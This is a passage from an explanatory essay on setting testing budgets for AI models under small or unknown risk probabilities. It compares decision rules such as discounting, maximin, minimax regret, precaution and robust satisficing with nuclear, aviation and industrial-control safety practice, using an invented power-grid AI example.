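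The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that discounting makes people careless as well as cautious. According to Kaczmarek's summary of the objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, discounters will accept gambles with "arbitrarily high risk for arbitrarily little reward". An operator who ignored probabilities below one in a million would run a 1 in 1.1 million risk of blacking out the whole country to save a dollar. Two later critics found problems of consistency. Cibinel argued that discounting can avoid fanaticism only by ranking options in a circle. Kosonen showed that a refined version leaves people open to a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to make them worse off.

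Kaczmarek suggests ignoring outcomes because they are outlandish, not because they are improbable. In one example, a stranger promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In another, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. The two outcomes could be equally unlikely, but snow fits our understanding of the world and magic would overturn it. Kaczmarek thinks it is rational to ignore the stranger but not the warlord.

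On this view, the grid operator couldn't ignore a blackout that needs a rare combination of heat, high demand and a failed transformer, because nothing about it is strange. Loss of control over a very capable AI system is a harder case. Some people regard it as fantasy, but anyone who gives real weight to the views of worried specialists can't call it outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense. The test therefore works less well in the disputes that affect AI budgets than it does in cases involving magicians.

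### How grouping changes the answer

A threshold gives different answers depending on how people group the risks. Suppose 10,000 industrial sites each have a one in a million chance per year of a disaster that costs $2 billion, and everybody ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000. The owner of each site ignores the risk. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one disaster somewhere is

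1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If each site's owner treats the probability of a failure there as too small to count, each spends nothing on testing. A national regulator can't ignore the total across all sites, which is $20 million of expected harm a year. The owners and the regulator reach different conclusions even though nobody is wrong about the facts. Basing the decision on expected harm avoids this problem, because each site's share is $2,000 a year and the shares add up to the regulator's figure.

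If the sites all run the same AI model, a single shared fault could cause a disaster at every one of them at once.

| What the decision-maker considers | Yearly chance | Expected disasters per year | Verdict with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster at one site | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | Ignore |
| At least one disaster among 10,000 independent sites | About 1% | 0.01 | Count |
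| A disaster at all 10,000 sites from one shared fault | 1 in a million | 0.01 | Ignore |

The regulator would count the scattered accidents and ignore the chance of losing every site at once, although the expected number of disasters is the same. Most people would worry more about losing every site at once. A threshold on probability therefore leaves out the tail risk that evaluations of a widely shared model ought to look for.

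The choice of time period causes the same problem, since one site's risk over 50 years is about 1 in 20,000, which is above the threshold. The level of detail in the description causes it too. A blackout with a 1% yearly chance can be described as 8,760 different blackouts, one for each hour in which it might begin, each with a chance of about 1 in 876,000. Someone who ignored them one at a time would ignore the whole 1% risk.

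Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting, which ranks all possible results from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of probability at each end. Splitting the blackout by the hour no longer matters, because all 8,760 versions are grouped together at the bad end. But the cut-off is still abrupt. If it is set at 1 in 100,000, a $1 loss with a probability just above it can count for more than the destruction of a country with a probability just below it. Tail discounting also doesn't settle whose results to include, so the site owner and the regulator may still disagree.

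### A range of reasonable attitudes

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes and rules out only the extremes. Full fanaticism is irrational because, in gambles like the St Petersburg game, a fanatic knowingly ends up with a worse deal than one available from the start.

The opposite extreme holds that a sure improvement always beats a small enough change in the probability of anything else. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, each with a value of 10, and a person thinks a sure gain of 1 outweighs any loss that has only a 1 in 10 chance. The person accepts a deal that adds 1 to every future and takes 10 from the first. They then accept a deal that adds 1 to every future and takes 10 from the second, and so on. After ten deals, every future has gained 10 and lost 10, so the person is back where they began despite having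 approved of every change. With a threshold of one in a million, the same thing happens after a million deals.

Between these extremes, two people can respond differently to a very small chance of an enormous loss and both be rational. For instance, someone may place an upper limit on value, or have no settled preference between a safe bet and a long shot. If Tarsney is right, an operator that refuses to pay the consultant is not making an error, and paying a little may not be an error either.

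Tarsney then argues that this freedom is narrower in practice than it sounds, using the same mathematics as Wilkinson. Anyone who cares impartially about all lives is uncertain about a great deal of value that they can't affect. Uncertainty about the number and welfare of past humans alone amounts to billions of lives, and counting animals would add far more. Against this background, a long shot with enormous stakes dominates a sure gain if its probability is higher than roughly

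size of the sure gain ÷ spread of the background uncertainty

A charity can save a life for about $3,500. If the spread is one billion lives, a long shot that costs the same needs a probability of about one in a billion to beat the charity. Counting past animals lowers this threshold further. Tarsney estimates that $3,500 spent on preventing human extinction would reduce the risk by between 1 in 7 trillion and 1 in 3 billion. After adjusting the estimates for the chance that humanity survives but achieves little, and the threshold for animals, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Tarsney thinks the long shot probably wins.

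The argument is much firmer when the stakes are small compared with the background uncertainty, because any theory that respects stochastic dominance then nearly always agrees with expected value. A $2 billion blackout is small in this sense. At $3,500 a life, $2 billion would save about 570,000 lives, while the background uncertainty is in the billions. A government that gave equal weight to everyone's welfare should therefore use ordinary expected harm for the grid model, whatever it thinks about Pascal's mugger. The argument doesn't apply to a company that cares only about its own losses.

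When the probability of a disaster is far below the threshold, Tarsney's view leaves people free to decide whether to guard against it. For example, anyone might at any moment be carrying a new germ that could wipe out humanity. Maximizing expected value with astronomical stakes could require everybody to wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney's view doesn't require this, because the chance is too small compared with the burden of the precaution.

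### Which estimates are small enough to dispute?

Most of the probabilities that determine evaluation budgets are nowhere near the ones in these stories.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any one of 24 AI risks within five years, with precautions (average of surveyed experts) | More than 1 in 20 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 (median superforecaster) | About 1 in 260 |
| A serious fault in the grid model (invented) | 1 in 1,000 |
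| The reduction in catastrophic risk at which $10 billion of AI safety measures breaks even, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation | 1 in 65,000 |
| Pascal's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| The devil's last ticket works | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

People can dispute the accuracy of the first four probabilities, but hardly anyone would call them too small to count. The United States paid for an even smaller reduction in risk with its asteroid programme. An AI risk reported as one in a billion isn't clearly in the disputed range either, because the chance that the analysis is flawed is usually much larger than that.

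Some arguments in the disputed range rely on future generations. Tarsney's 2023 paper quotes Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk of extinction by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth far more than a billion lives. A reduction that small (1 in 10²⁰) could be worth so much only if the future population were enormous.

The mugger's argument fails if the calculation counts only people alive today. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, the largest possible loss is $80 quadrillion. At the 1 in 10 quadrillion probability that Pascal gave, the expected harm is $8. If the calculation also includes 10 billion people per century for the next billion years, the same probability justifies spending $100 million. The fanaticism debate therefore matters a great deal if a budget relies on those future people, and very little otherwise.

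Leaving some people out of a budget, as Shulman and Thornley do, doesn't imply that their lives have no value. A power company can leave them out because its customers pay for the testing and expect the company to protect their electricity supply.

### One more test or the whole programme?

The probabilities look far smaller if the operator considers one test at a time. The grid model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the serious fault. Suppose that, if the fault is present, each 50-cent test has a 1 in a million chance of revealing it. The next test then has a 1 in a billion chance of finding the fault. An operator that ignored chances below 1 in a million would not buy that test or, for the same reason, any of the others.

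But the $0.64 million programme consists of 1.28 million such tests, which together have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of finding the fault. If the operator refused each test as negligible, it would give up $1.3 million of expected benefit to save $0.64 million. It should decide on the programme as a whole, then use marginal value to decide where to stop. The first test costs 50 cents and is worth $1.80 on average, so the operator shouldn't reject it just because its probability of finding the fault is tiny.

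Tarsney's earlier paper explains why the one-test view is misleading. A small probability is different from a small change in a probability that isn't small. A single vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Similarly, the next test only slightly changes the risk that an undetected fault will cause a blackout, which is about 1 in 1,000 with or without the test. A rule that ignores improbable disasters wouldn't exclude this risk, because it isn't small enough. Only a rule that ignores small changes would reject the test, and such a rule leads to the circle of ten deals.

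The same reasoning applies to a whole programme that makes a small contribution to a national or global problem. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, a programme that reduces it by 3 in a million leaves it at almost 1%. About 3,300 equal reductions would remove the risk, but a government that dismissed each one as too small would be left with the full 1%. Each reduction still has to be worth its price.

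### When testing adds a risk of its own

If small probabilities of harm from deploying a system count, so do small probabilities of harm from delaying it. Testing takes time, and the delay may raise some other risk. Suppose the grid model would also catch dangerous overloads that staff miss, lowering the yearly chance of a $2 billion blackout by 1 in 1,000. Each month of delay then adds a 1 in 12,000 chance of such a blackout.

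The main testing programme is still worthwhile if it takes a month, because it has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of preventing a blackout, after allowing for repairs that don't fully work. Suppose engineers then propose another month of tests for a much rarer fault, with a one in a million chance of preventing a blackout. The extra month would raise the risk of a blackout about 80 times as much as the tests would lower it. The operator should skip these tests, or run them while the model works under supervision on a few lines. It can decide this without setting a threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

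Perhaps nobody knows whether delaying an AI system's release makes the largest disasters more or less likely. A careful developer that waits a month gives safety researchers more time, but may also let a careless rival take the lead. Tarsney notes that if history is sensitive enough to small events, every choice might have a substantial and almost equal chance of causing or preventing a catastrophe. It is then hard to take seriously a claim that one more month of testing lowers the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion, because the evidence can't show whether the extra month raises or lowers the risk.

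This doesn't refute fanaticism, because the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly and a fanatic would have to act on whatever slight difference remained. But the consultant who wants the testing budget must not only name an enormous loss but also show that testing makes it less likely, after counting everything the delay might cause.

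## What can decide the budget when the probability is unknown?

Sometimes an operator has no usable estimate of the probability of failure, because experts disagree by a factor of a thousand or nobody has seen a comparable system fail. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where the probabilities are known. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), decision science has no agreed way of handling uncertain catastrophes.

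Leaving a danger out of an analysis because its probability is unknown in effect treats that probability as zero. Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it couldn't quantify the risk. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring catastrophes of this kind, including runaway AI, could seriously skew an analysis.

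Another option is to treat every possibility as equally likely. If the grid operator lists two possibilities, that its AI model has a serious fault or that it doesn't, the chance of a fault is 50%. If the operator instead lists an overload fault, a voltage fault and no fault, the chance rises to two in three, though nobody has learned anything about the model. Sunstein (2024) calls the method "essentially arbitrary" in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*.

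### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis asks how likely the fault would have to be for a programme to pay for itself:

break-even probability = cost of the programme ÷ harm it would prevent if the fault were present

If the fault exists, the grid operator's $0.64 million programme would prevent about $1.3 billion of harm on average. Ignoring false alarms, the programme pays for itself if the probability of a fault is above about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. If the evidence supports anything from 0.1% to 1.1%, as in the earlier example of belief and plausibility, the whole range is above break-even and the operator should go ahead.

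Sunstein recommends the method when the uncertain quantity is known to fall within a limited range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. The method fails when the range includes the break-even point. If an operator knows only that the probability of a fault is between zero and one, comparing it with a break-even probability of 1 in 2,000 doesn't help.

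Even when break-even analysis works, it only shows whether to approve or reject a programme that somebody has already designed. The $0.64 million programme as a whole pays for itself if the probability is above 1 in 2,000, but its last dollar does so only above 1 in 1,000. At a probability of 1 in 1,500, the programme would be better than no testing, but a $0.44 million programme would be better still.

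An operator whose range of probability estimates includes the break-even point could wait for more data. Circular A-4, the US guidance to regulators, suggests deferring a decision when data are lacking, but warns that delay has costs too. The government replaced this 2003 version in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Waiting helps only if the new data can settle the question, and ordinary use reveals almost nothing about a very rare fault.

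### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of switching on the grid model is a $2 billion blackout, and the worst outcome of leaving it off is losing whatever it would have saved. If those savings are less than $2 billion, the operator leaves the model off, and testing can't change the decision because any test might miss the fault. Spending more on testing makes a miss less likely but never impossible, so an operator trying to eliminate the worst case by testing would never reach a point at which to stop.

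A milder version does have a stopping point. The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Sunstein quotes, thought that when probabilities are unknown and the options have equally good best cases, people should act as if the worst outcome were certain. For the grid model, this means assuming that the fault is present but still counting the price of the tests and their chance of finding it. The best budget is then about $4.1 million. That might be affordable for one fault, but an operator who can imagine 1,000 equally costly faults, each needing its own tests, would have to spend $4.1 billion.

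Sunstein makes a similar objection. Suppose a society faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing a single catastrophe and have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain to occur.

Economists have also complained that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of disaster. Sunstein rejects this complaint because it assumes that people know the chance is slight, and maximin is meant for cases in which they don't.

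The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule suitable only when people can't assign probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, choosing the second option is clearly sensible, even though it gives up the chance of an extra $50.

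Real precautions usually cost more than $50. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by guarding against it. Maximin is most reasonable when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, their possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case doesn't require a very large sacrifice. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and wealth.

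By this standard, spending $0.64 million on testing is easy to justify as a precaution against a $2 billion blackout. Leaving the model off is harder to justify if running it would spare thousands of customers a power cut every summer.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which would exclude the consultant's invented loss of $10²⁴. But as Sunstein observes, judging a threat unrealistic already involves some judgement about its probability.

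### Minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the outcome the best available choice would have had. Under minimax regret, a decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table shows the grid operator's regret, averaged over whether the tests find the fault.

| Choice | Regret if there is no fault | Regret if there is a fault | Largest regret |
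|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the $0.64 million programme | $0.64 million | None | $0.64 million |
| Don't test | None | About $1.3 billion | About $1.3 billion |

The operator should clearly test, but minimax regret would justify the same programme at any price up to about $650 million. With only two options and two possible states of the world, the rule always gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance of a fault. It therefore favours evaluation whenever the possible loss is much larger than the cost of the tests, however far-fetched the fault.

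Unlike break-even analysis, the rule can set a budget. If the operator can choose any amount, spending about $3.0 million minimizes its largest possible regret. Spending less would increase its regret if there were a fault, because testing would prevent less harm, and spending more would increase its regret if there were no fault, because more money would be wasted.

A known flaw is that an option nobody wants can change the choice between two others. Suppose the operator's board will consider only a $3 million programme and a $4 million one.

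- If there is no fault, the larger programme wastes an extra $1 million.
- If there is a fault, the smaller programme leaves the operator about $2.9 million worse off on average.

The board therefore chooses $4 million. Then somebody points out that the operator could do no testing. That option has a possible regret of about $1.8 billion, so nobody supports it. But adding it means the board now measures waste against spending nothing, and the largest regret becomes $3 million for the smaller programme and $4 million for the larger. The board switches to the smaller programme, although nothing about either programme has changed.

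Mogensen and Thorstad (*Tough enough?*, 2022) raise this problem for rules that use regret to decide what counts as good enough. They also think regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented made the Earth uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe but involve no regret in this technical sense.

### The precautionary principle

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. Regulation's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002) describes the weakest versions as ones to which "no reasonable person could object". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments have a legal duty to apply the principle to AI, because international law requires them to protect the right to life. The weak form gives the grid operator a reason to do some testing but doesn't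 help it decide how much.

In its strong form, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes this attitude toward advanced AI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he asks people who think the danger is imaginary for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the principle is meant for exactly this combination of extreme severity and unknown likelihood. They want developers to evaluate risks carefully before taking them. They also cite surveys in which many researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, so their case doesn't rest only on the probability being unknown.

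In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that the standard of evidence should rise with the severity and irreversibility of the possible failure, but accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. A developer asked for proof of safety could therefore keep testing forever.

A regulator's risk threshold can determine when testing may stop, and therefore the budget. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI be required to show that their risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. If the regulator required the grid operator to show that a test reveals a fault less than once in a million tries, the operator would need 3 million tests without a fault, which would cost $1.5 million at 50 cents each. The regulator would face the hard question of where to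 set the threshold. Some properties may be impossible to demonstrate, however much is spent. *Taking control* (2023) called for a ban on AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless developers could show that it was safe, but conceded that experts did not know how to show this.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known objection to the strong form, which it calls "literally paralyzing". Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids whatever hasn't been proven safe forbids everything. If the grid model might catch dangerous overloads that staff miss, the operator can prove neither that switching it on is safe nor that leaving it off is.

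Bengio answers a related complaint, that caution about AI would delay enormous benefits. He argues that finding a cure for cancer a little later is acceptable if haste means risking everyone's death or the loss of democracy. This is a good reply when delay only postpones a benefit and a mistake would be permanent. It is weaker for the grid, because a region can recover from a blackout, and people may die during the delay in power cuts that the model could have prevented.

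Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends a narrower version of the principle that applies only when catastrophe is possible. He argues partly that people sometimes underrate catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits are distant. Narrowing the principle reduces the paralysis because fewer choices carry a possible catastrophe on both sides, but the problem remains for the choices that do.

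### Robust satisficing

An operator can also look for a budget that is acceptable under many different assumptions, rather than the best one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this robust satisficing. The decision-maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed computer methods for doing this. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a climate policy study that compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for new technology, and both together. The researchers tested these policies in a simulated economy under 1,611 combinations of plausible assumptions, each representing a possible future. They could then see which conditions favoured the combined policy over the tax alone, without first deciding how likely each future was.

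The grid operator can do something similar with a table. Each figure is the cost of testing plus the remaining expected harm, in millions of dollars.

| Probability of a fault | No testing | $0.64 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
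| 1 in 10 | 200 | 71 | 30 | 23 |

Suppose the operator considers any total up to $6 million acceptable. The $1.5 million and $3.0 million programmes are acceptable at four of the five probabilities, while the smaller programme and no testing are each acceptable at only three. The operator could reasonably choose the $1.5 million programme because it is the cheaper of the first two. If the operator accepted totals up to $25 million, only the $3.0 million programme would be acceptable at all five probabilities.

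Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Each probability counts as a voter, and the budget with the most approvals wins. They recommend a fixed standard of acceptability, like the $6 million limit, because adding or removing a budget then can't change how the others score. Under a standard based on regret, those scores could change.

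Mogensen and Thorstad's main worry is that the method may bring probabilities back in unnoticed. Counting rows treats each row as equally important, which looks much like treating them as equally likely. If the operator had listed probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, all four options would have passed in every row, and the table would have given no reason to test. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply: when the evidence doesn't point to a single correct probability, the rows aren't competing guesses at one, so weighting them isn't the same as saying how likely each is to be true. They doubt this will persuade everyone. The reply also fails if the rows are possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

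### The probability behind each budget

Any budget for the grid model implies a probability of a fault, namely the probability at which the expected-harm formula would recommend spending that amount.

| Rule | Answer for the grid model | Can it set an amount? | Chance of a fault that would justify the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even analysis | Buy the $0.64 million programme if the chance is above 1 in 2,000 | No | None implied |
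| Strict maximin | Leave the model off | No | None implied |
| Maximin that assumes the fault is present | $4.1 million | Yes, for each fault | Certainty |
| Minimax regret | $3.0 million | Yes | About 1 in 9 |
| Weak precaution | Do some testing | No | None implied |
| Strong precaution with a one-in-a-million threshold | $1.5 million | Yes, once a regulator sets the threshold | About 1 in 180 |
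| Robust satisficing with a $6 million limit | $1.5 million or $3.0 million | Only from a list of options | About 1 in 180 or 1 in 9 |

The economist Milton Friedman thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty was pointless, because people behave as if they had assigned probabilities to everything. Sunstein replies that the way two Labradors react to cars and strangers also implies probabilities. It doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds, or that anyone should rely on their estimates.

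The translation is still a useful check. An operator who can't estimate the probability of a fault may be quite sure that it is below 1 in 9, which is enough to reject a $3.0 million budget as too large.

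## How do critical infrastructure industries handle rare failures?

Operators must decide how much evidence to require before using a system, even when they can't estimate the chance of a fault. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and industrial control have faced this problem for decades. They usually begin by classifying how much damage a failure could do, then decide how rare such a failure must be and require evidence to match. The cost of that evidence determines the testing budget.

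### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

By 1975 about 50 large water-cooled power reactors were running in the United States, and none had melted its fuel. Together they had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By the rule of three, 200 reactor-years without a meltdown rules out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. At that rate, 50 reactors would average about three meltdowns every four years.

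The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk of reactor accidents by calculation. Its team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, drew event trees for thousands of possible accidents and fault trees for the safety systems. They used data on how often pumps, pipes and valves fail and how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. This let them estimate how often a whole safety system would fail, even where nobody had records of such a failure.

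The team estimated the total chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. To estimate deaths, they worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. The largest accident they reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a probability of about one in a billion. The study took three years and 70 person-years of work, and cost about $4 million.

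The team admitted that there was "no way of proving" that they had considered every accident that mattered, though they thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. The NRC later asked seven outside experts to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the margins of error "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because the study had errors in both directions. It dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once, but it also did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary.

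### What Three Mile Island showed

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps in its secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance problem. A relief valve opened to release the rising pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps that the core needed.

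*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history named after the document number of the study it covers, compares the study's predictions with the Three Mile Island accident. The study team had not identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed. They had also analysed a different reactor design. But they had recognised that a small leak could start a meltdown, at a time when most safety work focused on large pipe breaks. Bartel also credits them with predicting that the building around the reactor would contain the damage.

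The study's ranking of dangers therefore proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk of a meltdown. At the estimated rate, 50 reactors had about a 1 in 100 chance of a meltdown in four years. A single accident can't show whether the estimate was too low or the industry was unlucky. Regulators could have acted on the warning about small leaks without settling that question. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error. The study had also identified the danger of a plant losing all its electrical power, but the NRC, which had paid for the study, did not adopt a rule on this until 1988.

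### The one-in-a-billion target in aviation

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each kind of failure according to its severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, uses these limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
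| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one before. This matches expected-harm reasoning if each class of failure is about 100 times as bad as the last.

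The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all systems together should cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could kill people, each can have only a hundredth of that allowance. Dividing the total this way prevents many individually acceptable risks from adding up to an unacceptable one.

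Testing alone can't show that a failure is this rare, because that would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Manufacturers can calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, but the FAA says that a calculation by itself is generally insufficient because its inputs are uncertain. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If a power grid followed this rule, an AI model could not send switching instructions directly to the breakers, however well it had performed in tests. A separate safeguard, such as an interlock, would also have to fail before a bad instruction could black out a region.

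### Why software has no agreed failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail by recording how often similar pumps wear out, but software doesn't wear out. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from design mistakes and disappear only when somebody changes the design. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so a backup computer running the same program offers no protection against them.

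Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aviation software, says in its *Introduction to DO-178C* that there is no agreed way to calculate how often mistakes in that software will cause failures. The FAA says that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many. It therefore accepts evidence about how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous the development must be.

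DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, turns this principle into a list of objectives that cover development from writing requirements to testing the finished code. Some objectives require somebody other than the developer to check the work. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the number of objectives and how many require this independent check.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
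|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

From level C to level A, the acceptable failure rate falls by a factor of 10,000, but the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71. The number of objectives that need an independent check roughly quadruples. Much of the added effort for the most dangerous software therefore goes into having other people look for the developer's mistakes. These counts are only a rough guide to cost, because some objectives take far more work than others.

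Nobody has measured whether software that meets all 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation about development methods also applies here, so even an unbroken record of success on earlier projects supports only modest confidence in the next one. Regulators accept careful development because they have no practical way to measure such a low failure rate.

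### How often to check a backup

For hidden failures, such as a backup that breaks without anyone noticing, the FAA's guidance does lead to a definite amount of testing. One way to satisfy the FAA is to show that

failure rate × longest time the failure could stay hidden ≤ 1/1,000

If a backup fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the airline has to check it at least every 100 hours. The chance that it is broken when the main system fails is then at most 1 in 1,000. If the main system fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is about one in a billion per hour.

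An interlock on a power grid is this kind of backup. If it breaks without warning about once every 100,000 hours, or 11 years, the grid operator would need to test it roughly every four days. The tests would catch a worn-out part, but repeating them would never reveal a design mistake that they don't trigger.

People are also a backup, but the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a number on their errors. It asks the manufacturer to verify that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to do what is needed in time. The event tree for the grid model assumed that staff approve one in ten of the dangerous instructions that get past the interlock. Instead of using that figure, an assessor who followed the FAA's approach would ask whether staff can recognise such an instruction and have time to check it.

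### Safety integrity levels in industrial control

Factories, refineries and power stations often use safety functions, which are specific protective actions such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the levels for functions that act only when something goes wrong. The last column of the table adds the number of tests without a failure that the rule of three would require to show that a function meets the minimum requirement for each level.

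| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,000 |

To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety function to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose the grid model and its human supervisor would cause a blackout once in 1,000 years without the interlock, and the tolerable rate is once in 500,000 years. The interlock has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which requires SIL 2.

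When the function depends on software, the developer has to use more demanding methods for each higher level. Khlaaf describes two obstacles to applying this approach to AI. Many of the methods that justify confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proofs about the code, don't transfer to machine-learning models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. It is also hard to set a tolerable risk for a particular danger when nobody can quantify the new ways these models fail.

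An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the AI model out of the safety function. If a simple interlock meets SIL 2, the model doesn't have to meet any SIL for the dangers that the interlock blocks. The operator can spend most of its assurance budget on a device that engineers know how to check. But this works only for dangers that the interlock can recognise. An interlock that measures the load on each power line would not stop a plan that keeps every line within its limit but cuts off a hospital.

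### ALARP and gross disproportion

Even when a risk is below the tolerable limit, British safety law requires companies to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

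Suppose an extra interlock costs $3 million and would prevent $1 million of expected harm. An operator comparing only those two figures wouldn't buy it. Under ALARP, the operator must buy it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The interlock would therefore be required if the limit were ten times the benefit, but not if it were twice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has no fixed formula, but it mentions factors of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones in its guidance.

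The rule can also set a testing budget. If D is the disproportion factor, the operator keeps testing until the next dollar prevents less than 1/D dollars of harm. With the detection curve used for the grid model, the budget becomes

x = k ln(D × prL/k)

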